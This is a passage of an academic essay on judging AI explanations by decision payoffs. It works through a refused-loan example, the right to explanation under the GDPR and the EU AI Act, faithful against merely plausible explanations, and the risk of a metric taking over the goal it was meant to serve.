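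The evidence is even weaker for skills that people already have and have used at work for years. Buçinca and colleagues cite a case in which a system was discontinued after years of use, and staff turned out to have lost accounting skills. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) mentions an observational study that reports a loss of skill in colonoscopy. It also describes a four-week study in which conversations with an AI improved people's judgement of claims at the time, but their unaided accuracy fell over the course of the study. That study had no comparison group, so the fall may have had nothing to do with the AI.

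### Putting later decisions into the payoff

Suppose a clinic has to choose between two ways of presenting its AI. With design A, doctors get 85% of diagnoses right while they have the AI and 60% right later without it. With design B, they get 78% and 70% right. A standard experiment would favour A. But if s is the share of all decisions that doctors make without the AI, their overall accuracy is

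A: 0.85(1 − s) + 0.60s = 0.85 − 0.25s

B: 0.78(1 − s) + 0.70s = 0.78 − 0.08s.

B is better when s is above 0.07 / 0.17, or about 41%.

The same calculation works for real results. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the contrast with a predicted choice did two percentage points worse than the ordinary explanation when people had the AI, and eight points better afterwards. On these figures, the contrast is better overall if people make more than 20% of their decisions without the AI. However, the two-point difference could easily be chance, and if it is, the contrast is better if any decisions are unassisted.

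A defender of the rational-agent framework can therefore reply that it can account for learning if researchers include later decisions in the payoff. Researchers could then calculate an explanation's behavioural value, the difference it makes to people's average payoff, over both periods.

The arithmetic works, but the researcher has to decide how far ahead to count. Suppose doctors make 200 decisions with the AI and then 20 a month without it. Design B leads to 14 fewer correct diagnoses than A in the first period and two more a month afterwards, so it catches up after seven months. A researcher would therefore choose A when counting six months of unassisted work but B when counting a year. If B's advantage instead halves every month, its total gain (2 + 1 + 0.5 + …) never exceeds four diagnoses, and A is better over any period. Tests taken minutes after the last assisted case can't show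 whether B's advantage would last or fade.

The share of unassisted decisions is just as uncertain, and it may depend on the design. If doctors trained with A do badly alone, the clinic has a reason never to let them work without the AI, which then makes A look like the right choice. The stakes may also differ. If mistakes made without the AI matter twice as much, perhaps because it tends to be unavailable in emergencies, B is better once 26% of decisions are unassisted, instead of 41%. In a school, practice answers have little value in themselves, so nearly all the weight belongs on what students can do later. By that standard, the 127% improvement in practice grades in Bastani and colleagues' experiment had almost no value.

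Extending the payoff to include later decisions doesn't fix the benchmark, though. The ideal agent in *Explanations are a Means to an End* already knows how every signal relates to the true state, so it has nothing to learn about irregular borders or the AI's weaknesses, and explanations remain redundant for it. Comparing doctors with this agent can show how far they fall short in each period, but not how much of the shortfall a better explanation could have removed.

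Researchers could instead use an agent that starts out uncertain and learns. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know how to use the clinic's written notes to recognise 34 of the healthy patients whom the AI flags. An explanation that teaches this takes effort worth 0.2. If reading the notes takes no extra effort, the knowledge saves 34 per 1,000 patients, or 0.034 per patient, so the explanation is worth reading only if the agent will see at least six patients.

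Researchers who use such an agent as a benchmark have to specify what it believes at the start and how much it can learn from each explanation. This is easier in the nutrition experiments than in most settings because the pretest measured what people already knew, and each explanation stated the fact needed to answer the final question. A perfect learner who believed the explanations would have scored 1 on Gajos and Mamykina's measure, while people scored 0.342 at best with the AI. Calculating what a perfect learner would gain from a heatmap of a skin lesion is much harder, because the heatmap doesn't state the rule the doctor is supposed to learn.

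## Explanations that let people contest decisions and hold others to account

An AI's explanations can serve people who have no say in a decision, such as a rejected job applicant or a regulator who reviews the case later, as well as decision-makers such as doctors who learn from them. Accuracy measures mostly miss the first use. If a bank refuses someone a loan and then explains why, the explanation comes too late to change the loan officer's answer. The bank may never learn that it made a mistake, because it can't observe whether the applicant would have repaid.

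### One refused loan

Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60 points. It refuses an applicant who scores 52:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score for everyone | 30 |
| Income of €40,000, at one point per €1,000 | +40 |
| One missed payment in the past two years | −10 |
| Moved home in the past year | −8 |
| Total | 52 |

She might want an explanation so she can check for errors. Suppose the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name. Without it she would score 62 and get the loan, but she can't discover the mistake unless she knows what data the bank used.

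If the data are right, she may want to know what to change. She needs eight more points, which she could get by earning €48,000 or by waiting until a year after her move. Computer scientists call the ability to get a better decision in this way *recourse*.

Or she may think that moving home is a bad reason to refuse anyone a loan. She is then asking the bank to justify its rule, and neither a correct record nor advice on reaching 60 points would do that. To hold the bank accountable, someone must also be able to demand that justification and impose consequences if it is poor.

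### What a counterfactual leaves out

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using counterfactual explanations to help people understand decisions, contest them and change future ones. For a rejected loan applicant, the explanation would describe the smallest change to the applicant's features that would have led the model to approve the loan. The bank could give this explanation without revealing how the model works.

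Which point is nearest depends on how one measures distance. The refused applicant could have got the loan by earning €8,000 more, moving earlier, or not missing the payment. The scoring table doesn't specify how many euros of income equal a month of waiting. If the bank mentions only the income, its explanation is true, but she doesn't find out about the missed payment.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, think that counterfactuals are valuable mainly because they help people get a better result next time. They point out that even Wachter and colleagues concede that someone who wants to contest a decision will probably need to understand its logic. The only example Wachter and colleagues give of a counterfactual supporting a challenge involves inaccurate or missing data. Even as advice, a counterfactual is useful only if it concerns something the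 person can change, and developers have to design for that deliberately.

Selbst and Barocas also object that this approach takes the bank's rule as given. It makes the applicant responsible for avoiding a bad result, even though the people who designed the rule may be at fault.

### Describing a rule and justifying it

If the bank published its whole scoring table, the applicant could check every figure but still wouldn't know whether the rule about moving home was reasonable. Selbst and Barocas distinguish two problems that people often confuse. A model is *inscrutable* if people can't make sense of its rules even when they can inspect them, and *nonintuitive* if they can follow the rules but can't see why those rules should hold. Explanation techniques mostly deal with inscrutability. They describe how a model decides, and people then use their intuition to judge whether it should decide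 that way.

Explanations can help people challenge a model's predictions. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model for pneumonia patients had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone who knows a little about asthma could see that something was wrong. The asthma patients in the data had done better, but only because they went to hospital earlier and received faster, more focused treatment.

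Intuition helps less with true patterns that nobody would have guessed, and much of machine learning's value comes from finding such patterns. Even if people who have just moved do default more often, the rule could still be unfair, for example if it mainly affects tenants whose landlords have sold their homes. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. A regulator could then ask whether the bank had checked the rule's effect on tenants, and how much accuracy the model would lose without the rule.

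Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people are owed a justification as well as a description. The argument is based on *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to adjust one's behaviour to known rules. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Lenders, employers and public authorities have great power over people who can't realistically avoid dealing with them.
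2. That power is fair and legitimate only if people can influence the rules, correct mistakes and plan around the rules.
3. They can't do these things if they don't know the rules or the reasons for them.
4. Explanations protect this ability better than the alternatives, at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.

Vredenburgh thinks people need a *normative* explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for it, to influence rules and correct mistakes. To plan, they need a *causal* explanation of what tends to produce the result the rule is meant to select for. The loan applicant can learn from a counterfactual about the model that staying in one place will add eight points to her score, but she would need a causal explanation to learn what helps borrowers repay. Acting on that explanation would make her a safer borrower, not just raise her score.

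The fourth step is the most open to challenge, since evidence of unfairness might be enough without any explanation. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several service jobs in the United States in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but each employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this evidence to file a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and they might learn their score without realizing that the employer's use of it was objectionable.

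Vredenburgh accepts that a simple explanation may leave out what matters, a detailed one may be too hard to use, and a personalised one may be too expensive for the decision-maker. She proposes a high-level description of the rules, with free expert help for those who need it. Her example is an Australian system whose flaw can be shown by describing its rule in one sentence. The system looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned $13,000 in half a year of seasonal work and nothing in the other half, the system would assume an income of $500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those in which the person had no income and was entitled to benefits.

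Few credit models are that simple. A short description that matches a model's decisions for 95% of applicants will be wrong about the other 5%, who may have the best grounds for an appeal.

### The case against a right to explanation

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that explanations can be valuable but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. The refused loan can illustrate all three problems.

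The applicant only needs to see her data to discover that the missed payment isn't hers. For this purpose, a right to inspect and correct personal records would be enough without a right to explanation.

The bank's table is easy to explain because it has only four lines. Taylor's *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* (2023) argues that people's reasons for wanting explanations call for something difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems. Selbst and Barocas note that a list of the main factors works badly when more than a handful matter, which is when people most need help.

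An explanation of an individual decision may also fail to reveal unfairness across many decisions. Suppose the bank refuses 30% of tenants and 15% of homeowners, though the two groups are equally likely to repay. An auditor with the bank's figures could detect this disparity, but a tenant with a perfect explanation of her own refusal could not. Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead.

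That recommendation works for the tenants but not for the woman whose record wrongly shows a missed payment. Correcting her record would barely change the bank's overall figures, so an audit could easily miss the error. The objections are persuasive against relying on individual explanations to expose every kind of unfairness, but weaker against requiring an explanation when someone wants to challenge a particular decision, especially if the mistake lies in how the bank used correct data.

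Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, object to the explanations themselves. They distinguish explainable AI from interpretable AI, which consists of models that people can understand directly, such as the bank's scoring table. They call explainable AI "fool's gold" for policymakers who want transparency. Interpretable models are sometimes less accurate, but Babic and Cohen would rather face that trade-off openly.

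Explanations could make people worse off by satisfying them too easily. Selbst and Barocas discuss tools that let people change their details and see how a model's output responds. They worry that these tools could "do more to placate than elucidate". After a few tries, a user may settle on a simple rule that fits what she saw but is wrong about the model, such as "each extra €1,000 helps by the same amount". She then feels informed and stops asking questions.

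### Do explanations help people notice unfairness?

The best-known experiment on empty reasons has nothing to do with AI. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had someone ask 120 people at a copying machine to let them go first. Some heard no reason, some heard a real one (being in a rush), and some heard only that the person had to make copies. The table gives the share who agreed:

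| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

When little was at stake, an empty reason worked as well as a real one, but when more was at stake, it worked no better than giving no reason. This is mildly reassuring for loan applicants, who have a lot at stake. But each group had only about 15 to 25 people, and agreeing to a stranger's request isn't much like accepting a bank's refusal.

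Explanations can expose a model's unfairness, depending on what they describe. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 crowdworkers to judge the fairness of a model that predicted reoffending. For some defendants, the model would have made a different prediction if their race had been different. Explanations of individual predictions exposed these cases better than explanations of the model as a whole.

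Explanations can also make unfairness harder to see. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied people who used an AI to guess occupations from short biographies. When the explanation highlighted words associated with gender, people overrode recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes. When it highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job, they tended to accept mistakes that fitted those stereotypes. Neither kind of explanation helped them tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

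A company could exploit this. In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a bail model that used race and gender. They then wrote explanations that closely matched the model's predictions but referred only to other features correlated with race and gender. These explanations made people with legal training more willing to trust the model.

Other studies examine whether people consider a process fair. Selbst and Barocas cite work by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others showing that people may find a proceeding fairer and more tolerable if it treats them with respect, even when they lose. Explanations of automated decisions seem to have a less dependable effect. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, found that the style of explanation affected people's sense of justice mainly when they could compare several styles, but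 a real applicant usually sees only one.

Higher fairness ratings aren't necessarily an improvement. Suppose an explanation raises the average fairness rating of fair refusals from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale, and that of unfair refusals from 3 to 4. People are more content with both kinds of refusal but no better at telling them apart. An explanation that helps people contest decisions should widen the gap between the two ratings.

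None of these experiments measured whether people appealed decisions or won their appeals. The closest evidence comes from a study of credit reports that the US Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2012. Of the 1,001 people who reviewed their reports with the researchers' help, 26% found at least one error that might matter, and 13% had a different credit score after disputing errors. About 5% had their scores improve enough to move them into a better risk category. So letting people inspect their data can lead to successful challenges, though it changes nothing for most people. The study had no comparison group without help, and it tested access to data, not explanations of decisions.

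Researchers could test explanations directly by randomly varying the explanations given to refused applicants and having experts independently review all the refusals. An explanation would be useful if it increased appeals against wrong refusals more than appeals against right ones.

### What European law requires

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. People subject to such decisions can request "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice explained what this phrase means.

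A mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the case as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed very good credit. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

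The Court of Justice held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, because they can't effectively exercise their right to contest an automated decision without understanding the reasons for it. The agency therefore had to explain how it reached the real result, including why that result differed from the one it gave CK. In effect, the ruling requires explanations to be faithful, a requirement that an accuracy measure doesn't include.

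An expert appointed by the Vienna court recommended giving CK the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the calculation. But the Court of Justice held that a complex formula or a description of every step isn't an adequate explanation, because it isn't concise and intelligible. It said it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, as Wachter and colleagues proposed.

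On its own, such an explanation could leave the loan applicant unaware of the missed payment. But the Court pointed out that the GDPR also gives people a separate right to see their data and check that it is correct, so she would be wise to use both rights.

If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A national law can't rule out access to trade secrets in advance. This arrangement also helps accountability, because an authority with technical staff can use a formula that would be useless to most customers.

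The EU's AI Act contains a second right, in *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk:

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with such effects, if the person considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for processing the data | The organisation using the AI |
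| What it must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it can cover a loan officer's decision made after considering an AI's score. Most research on reliance examines this kind of decision. The article covers credit decisions because AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article may therefore have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR.

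Its start date is also open to question. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and Article 86 has formally applied since then. But in June, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union had adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that left Article 86 unchanged but postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify systems like credit scoring as high-risk. Without those rules in force, it is hard to see which systems Article 86 covers, though one could argue that it refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses and so doesn't need them.

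The transitional rules make that argument difficult. For high-risk systems already on the market or in use before the postponed rules apply, the Act binds the organisations concerned only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduced a scoring model in 2026 may therefore owe no explanation under Article 86 until it significantly changes the model's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For now, people who want to contest a decision in the EU mostly have to rely on the GDPR.

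In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC calls for guidelines on Article 86 of the AI Act under which organisations would explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. BEUC also wants the explanations to help people recognise possible breaches of the Act, so that they can complain to the authorities that enforce it. It fears that the right to an explanation will otherwise be a formality.

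### Appealing as a decision problem

The affected person does make one decision, which is whether to appeal. If an appeal succeeds with probability q, success is worth G and appealing costs c, then she should appeal when

q × G > c, or equivalently q > c / G.

Suppose the loan would save the applicant €600 compared with borrowing elsewhere, and an appeal costs her €60 in time and trouble. She should appeal if her chance of success is above 10%. Suppose also that 5% of the bank's refusals are due to data errors, appeals against these succeed 80% of the time, and other appeals always fail. Before she receives an explanation, her chance of success is 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%.

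| What the applicant learns | Chance of success | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the bank refused | 4% | Don't appeal |
| An income of €48,000 would have been enough | 4% | Don't appeal |
| The data used, which contain a decisive error | 80% | Appeal |
| The data used, which are all correct | 0% | Don't appeal |

The second row assumes that the bank is equally likely to mention income whether or not there is an error. That explanation may help her plan, but it has no value for an appeal. Seeing the data is worth

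0.05 × (0.8 × €600 − €60) = €21

to the average refused applicant. Unlike the explanations that are redundant for an ideal agent, this one gives her information that she didn't have. She knows her own payment history but not what the bank has on file, and she finds the error by comparing the two.

The calculation also shows why a right to explanation may help some people more than others. If an applicant has to pay €500 for professional help with an appeal, the threshold rises to 83%. She shouldn't appeal even after finding the error, so an explanation alone doesn't help her. Vredenburgh proposes free expert help, which would help her.

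The same calculation applies to placation. Suppose an online form reduces the cost of an appeal to €6, so that appealing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 1%. An applicant with no explanation should appeal, because her expected gain is 0.04 × €600 − €6 = €18. If the bank assures her that its staff have checked her data, she may put her chance at 0.5% and give up. If the bank sends everyone the same assurance without checking anything, the message has cost her an expected €18. An ideal agent who knew the assurance was empty would ignore it, but a real applicant cannot know how the bank writes its letters.

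The model omits the effect of her appeal on other people. Suppose a successful appeal would lead the bank to fix how it matches names, and that ten other people would then get loans worth €600 to each of them. Without an explanation, a €60 appeal has an expected value of −€36 for her but 0.04 × 10 × €600 = €240 for them. She has no financial reason to appeal, although her appeal would be worthwhile overall. CK's dispute was over a phone contract for €10 a month. An Austrian court found in her favour in 2019, but she was still trying to get that decision enforced when the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later. Such a long dispute would not be financially worthwhile for one phone customer, but the ruling clarified the rights of everyone in the EU.

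The model also treats the bank's error rate as fixed, but BEUC expects the prospect of scrutiny to make companies more careful. If the bank responds by halving its errors, the value of seeing the data falls from €21 to €10.50 per refused applicant, because fewer errors are left to find. A researcher who measured only the gains from appeals would conclude that the right had become less useful, even though it had prevented half of the wrongful refusals.

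The applicant's objection to the rule about moving home is even harder to include. Someone can check whether she is ill or whether a payment is hers, but whether the bank ought to penalise people for moving isn't a state of the world in that sense. A researcher could let q be the probability that a court would strike down the rule, but this only predicts the court's decision and doesn't show whether the rule is justified.

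Some people also want an explanation even if it can't change anything. A researcher could add a payoff for receiving one, but Selbst and Barocas, while accepting that explanation has inherent value, say this value is hard to quantify or compare with other goals. For Vredenburgh, a right limits what decision-makers may do, so an applicant wouldn't have to show that she expects to gain from an explanation. But on that view, there is no right to explanations if they place an intolerable burden on those who must provide them.

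## Whether one payoff can cover every purpose of an explanation

When a bank explains why it refused a loan, the loan officer, the applicant and an auditor may each use the explanation to make a different decision. A researcher could define a separate payoff for each use. *Explanations are a Means to an End* claims more generally that researchers can treat any use of an explanation as a decision problem if there is a true state of the world and the person is uncertain about it when they act.

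The paper's examples go beyond advice on individual cases. When a developer uses explanations to debug a model, the unknown state is the correct labels of new cases, the action is the repaired model, and the payoff is that model's accuracy on those cases. When an auditor uses them to find out what went wrong in training, the state is the bias in the training data, and the payoff is 1 for naming it and 0 otherwise.

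The paper also tests a simplified audit. The researchers trained one text model on data with toxic comments and another on data without them. A language model acting as the judge then had to work out whether a text model had been trained on toxic comments, using an input and a list of the one to five internal features that mattered most. An ideal agent gained almost nothing from features beyond the third. The judge's accuracy rose by 2 percentage points with three features and by 4 with five, so with three it failed to use some of the information in the list. Because the judge was a language model, the test shows that researchers can score an audit this way, but not how well human auditors would do.

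Hullman and colleagues say that to evaluate people's decisions, researchers must also be able to score them consistently across participants. They say this rules out studies of emotional responses, for example. So they don't claim that everything people want from an explanation is a decision problem. Their claim covers only the purposes that meet their conditions.

### Judging an explanation by its goal

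Philosophers have reached a similar position without the mathematics. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people should use a type of explanation if and only if it furthers the end they have in mind. Specifying that end means saying what needs explaining, to whom, and why. A loan applicant might want to know why the bank refused her and, out of curiosity, how its model works internally. These two ends may need different explanations.

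Buchholz's main example is the counterfactual explanation, such as telling a loan applicant that she would have been approved with a higher income. He thinks this is a suitable way to help her contest the decision but not to help her get a better one, because it leaves out how the world works outside the model. For instance, a better-paid job might require her to move, and the bank deducts points for moving. Selbst and Barocas take almost the opposite view, that counterfactuals are mainly useful for getting a better result next time. Both sides judge the explanation by its goal but disagree about which goal it serves. Only evidence about what applicants do with such explanations could settle this disagreement.

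Buchholz also objected that European law didn't specify the purpose of its transparency requirements. The Court of Justice has since partly answered this for the GDPR by linking the right to an explanation with the right to contest a decision.

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, define a system as explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give them information that lets them draw the inferences they need for a purpose. They mention a hospital tool for detecting sepsis. Clinicians weren't interested in what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment would be the same whatever the cause, but they did want to know what data the tool used and how its developers had validated it.

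On this account, the people discussing whether the system is explainable set the relevant purpose, which may differ from what the audience wants. A regulator can therefore say that a bank's explanation is inadequate because applicants should be able to contest refusals, even if most applicants don't want to. *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the framework, treats explanation as an interaction rather than a transfer of information.

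Neither account can replace a payoff. Buchholz's account can rule out an explanation that doesn't serve the goal, but it doesn't determine which of two explanations is better if both serve it. Nyrup and Robinson leave open which purposes matter most and how to trade them off. The advantage of their approach is that people have to state such disagreements openly, whereas a researcher who starts with a payoff function may have settled them without noticing.

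### Useful but misleading

Lai and Tan's random highlights made people more accurate, although they showed nothing about how the AI worked. They were useful if accuracy is the payoff. But an auditor who believed them would look for faults in the wrong place, and someone appealing a decision would dispute reasons the model never used. Both need a *faithful* explanation, one that accurately represents how the model reached its prediction.

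Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" when a person is deciding a single case with an AI's advice. They judge an explanation in that setting by whether it helps the person check the answer. A path through a maze shows that the maze is solvable, even if the AI reached its answer in some other way. They accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a model or predict whether it will work on new cases.

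Fok and Weld's argument has an exception even for single decisions, and their own paper points towards it. They say that, at best, an explanation of the AI's reasoning can reveal that the AI is working in an unexpected way, so the person knows to disregard it. This requires a faithful explanation. If the clinic's AI highlights pen marks next to a lesion, the doctor has a reason to doubt the flag only if the AI really relied on the pen marks. If the highlights are invented, the doctor may reject a good flag. So faithfulness matters when people use the explanation to judge the AI, though not when they can check the answer itself. By Fok and Weld's own account, most tasks don't allow easy checks, so the exception could be large. However, they find little evidence that people judge an AI well from its explanations.

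None of this refutes the unifying claim. The person judging a hotel review and the auditor face different decision problems, because the unknown state is a fact about the review for the first and about the model for the second. The same highlights can have value in the first problem and none in the second, so a value calculated for only one of them should not be treated as the value of the explanation in general.

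Nyrup and Robinson add that misleading explanations are "parasitic" on honest ones, just as lies depend on the general assumption that people tell the truth. Random highlights presumably raise accuracy only while people take them for real explanations. A company that relied on them would have to keep its users misinformed, and a single-session experiment can't measure what happens when users find out the highlights are random.

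### Advice without a right answer

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For each dilemma, participants saw replies from three AI advisers and chose which one they would rather ask. The researchers prepared the replies in advance and used a questionnaire about each person's values to select replies and assign them to the advisers. One adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured but gave reasons based on a competing value. Another appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite option, for example by telling someone who put family first to take the promotion because the extra money would help the family. The third recommended the favoured option and appealed to the person's own values.

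People most often chose the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. It got 40% of the choices, about 10 percentage points more than the adviser that shared only the decision and 8 more than the one that shared both. Scoring advice by how often it matched the person's favoured option would have put this adviser last. The study doesn't show that this adviser gave better advice, though. The questionnaire determined which option counted as the person's own, and participants may have picked this adviser because they wanted to hear another view.

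A researcher could wait five years and use whether the parent is glad about the decision as the missing state, since that is a fact and is uncertain today. But the parent will experience only one of the two options, and the choice may change what they care about. A parent who takes the promotion may come to value their career more and be glad they took it, but they might have been equally glad if they had refused, in which case both options would count as right.

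The reply works for the factual parts of the question. Researchers can test whether an explanation gives the parent accurate expectations about how many evenings the new job would take up, or how likely another offer is. Nyrup and Robinson's definition covers a little more, because an explanation can help the parent work out what each option would mean for the family even if no choice is correct. Someone would still have to judge whether the parent's inferences were sound. The choice itself can't be scored, so by its own conditions the unifying claim doesn't apply to it.

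### Whose payoff?

*Explanation for Whom?* begins with a developer and a regulator who read the same feature-attribution plot and disagree about whether it explains anything. If they are asking different questions, a researcher can set up a decision problem for each and report both results, but the evaluation is harder when what benefits one person harms another.

For the refused loan applicants in the previous section, seeing the bank's data was worth €21 on average. One in twenty found a decisive error and appealed, and four fifths of those appeals succeeded. Suppose that each appeal costs the bank €200 to handle, and each loan it then grants earns it €100. Per refused applicant, disclosure costs the bank

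0.05 × €200 − 0.04 × €100 = €6.

A bank that cared only about its own payoff would keep the data to itself. If we add the two payoffs, disclosure is worth €15.

Adding the bank's and the applicant's payoffs assumes that a euro matters equally to both. The assumption makes little difference here, because disclosure remains the better policy unless a euro to the bank counts for more than 3.5 times as much as a euro to the applicant, and few people would defend such a weight. But if handling an appeal cost the bank €500, the bank's loss would equal the applicant's gain of €21, and the better policy would depend on whose euros counted for more.

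Testing a whole class of payoffs, as *Explanations are a Means to an End* proposes, doesn't resolve this kind of conflict. That method covers a person's own use of the information, but the bank loses money because of what the applicant does with it. So a single payoff works when the result holds for every weight that people would seriously defend. Otherwise, choosing the weight means deciding whose interests count for more, which is a political or ethical question.

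### Duties with a price

Some people are owed an honest explanation whether or not it improves any outcome. Nyrup and Robinson discuss an AI's prediction that a patient won't recover from a coma. If an explanation only had to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, an astrological one would count as good for relatives who believed in astrology. Nyrup and Robinson accept this odd result, but say the relatives will nearly always need the story to be true as well. Giving them a story that is only coherent would be paternalistic and perhaps manipulative, and medical ethics generally requires doctors to give patients truthful information.

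A payoff can include a penalty for breaking such a duty, but any finite penalty can be too low. If the hospital sets it at 10 and a comforting falsehood spares the relatives distress worth 11, the falsehood still has the higher payoff. An infinite penalty fails too, because if every available explanation has even a one-in-a-million chance of being false, every option has an infinite expected loss and the hospital can't rank them.

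It makes more sense to keep the duty to be truthful out of the payoff and use it to limit the options. The hospital would consider only explanations it has good reason to believe are true, and choose the most useful of those. This is still decision theory, and it works, but one payoff no longer covers every purpose, because the reason for excluding falsehoods comes from outside the calculation.

Some duties may not be absolute. Nyrup and Robinson mention the argument that, for a dying patient, a meaningful account of the end of their life could matter more than accuracy. They don't endorse it, but want their framework to leave room for it. Anyone who accepts the argument thinks other goods can outweigh the duty to be accurate, so a large finite penalty for breaching that duty would represent their view quite well.

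Decision problems are also useful for checking whether someone has met a duty. The court was uncertain whether the credit agency's account of CK's score matched the procedure the agency had actually used, and that question had a true answer.

### When the score takes over

A well-chosen payoff can still do harm if people start to treat it as the goal. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes how an institution or device offers people a simplified version, often a number, of their rich or still-developing values. That version then comes to dominate their decisions. Nguyen's examples include travellers who skipped the opera because it wouldn't add to their step counts, and American law students who stopped asking what they wanted from a school once a magazine had ranked all the schools.

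Nguyen argues that better numbers won't solve the problem. A large organisation needs measures that mean the same thing everywhere, so it has to leave out whatever depends on local circumstances. For example, a hospital might introduce explanations to help doctors understand their cases better, then choose between products by diagnostic accuracy because that is what it can measure. Its managers would still say they wanted understanding. Nguyen calls this *application capture*, because the number has replaced the value only in day-to-day decisions.

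Nguyen's own paper contains the best reply. Using a number as a proxy isn't value capture if people regularly compare it with what they really care about, and change or drop it when it stops serving that. Nguyen also accepts that a shared target can be worth its drawbacks in large common projects such as vaccination. So an experimenter who uses accuracy for one study, and says why, has done nothing wrong.

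This answers the objection in principle, but it is hard for institutions to do. When the United Nations published its Human Development Index, a ranking of countries by quality of life, the committee added a long report on how much the ranking oversimplified. According to research that Nguyen cites, governments largely ignored the report and came to care a great deal about their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. A paragraph on limitations in a research paper is unlikely to have more effect. A hospital would have to schedule reviews of its measure and give someone the authority to abandon it. None of Nguyen's cases involves AI explanations, so we can only guess how strong the effect would be there.

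### Three ways to combine purposes

Suppose a bank has to choose between two types of explanation for its loan model, which has ten hidden faults. A *plausible* explanation gives sensible-sounding reasons that the model may not have used. With it, loan officers decide 860 of 1,000 applications correctly, and auditors find two of the faults. With a *faithful* explanation, the officers get 840 right and the auditors find seven faults. The bank could compare the two in several ways:

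| Method | Plausible | Faithful | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payoff, where finding a fault is worth 2 correct decisions | 864 | 854 | Plausible is better |
| One payoff, where finding a fault is worth 10 correct decisions | 880 | 910 | Faithful is better |
| Separate measures | 860 correct, 2 faults | 840 correct, 7 faults | No overall ranking |
| Most correct decisions, if auditors find at least 5 faults | Fails | 840 | Faithful is better |

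To use a single payoff, the bank has to decide how many correct decisions finding a fault is worth. The faithful explanation leads to 20 fewer correct decisions but five more faults found, so it is better if each fault is worth more than four decisions. A fault in the model may affect hundreds of later applicants, so people who disagree about the exact figure might still all put it above four. If they can't agree even on that, the total will look precise without showing their disagreement.

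Reporting a separate measure for each purpose suits a research paper, whose readers may have different purposes. It also identifies any explanation that is worse than another on every measure. But a bank still has to choose one explanation, and a manager who prefers the plausible one can quote only the accuracy figures to support it.

A fixed requirement is the natural way to include a duty or a legal minimum. It is less suitable for goods that people are willing to trade off against each other, because the ranking can depend on where the bank sets the requirement. If auditors needed to find only two faults, both explanations would pass and the plausible one would rank higher. If the bank kept the original requirement of five faults and added one of 850 correct decisions, neither would pass. The method can also give strange results when an explanation just misses the requirement. If five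 faults were required, an explanation that led to 950 correct decisions and four faults found would rank below the faithful one.

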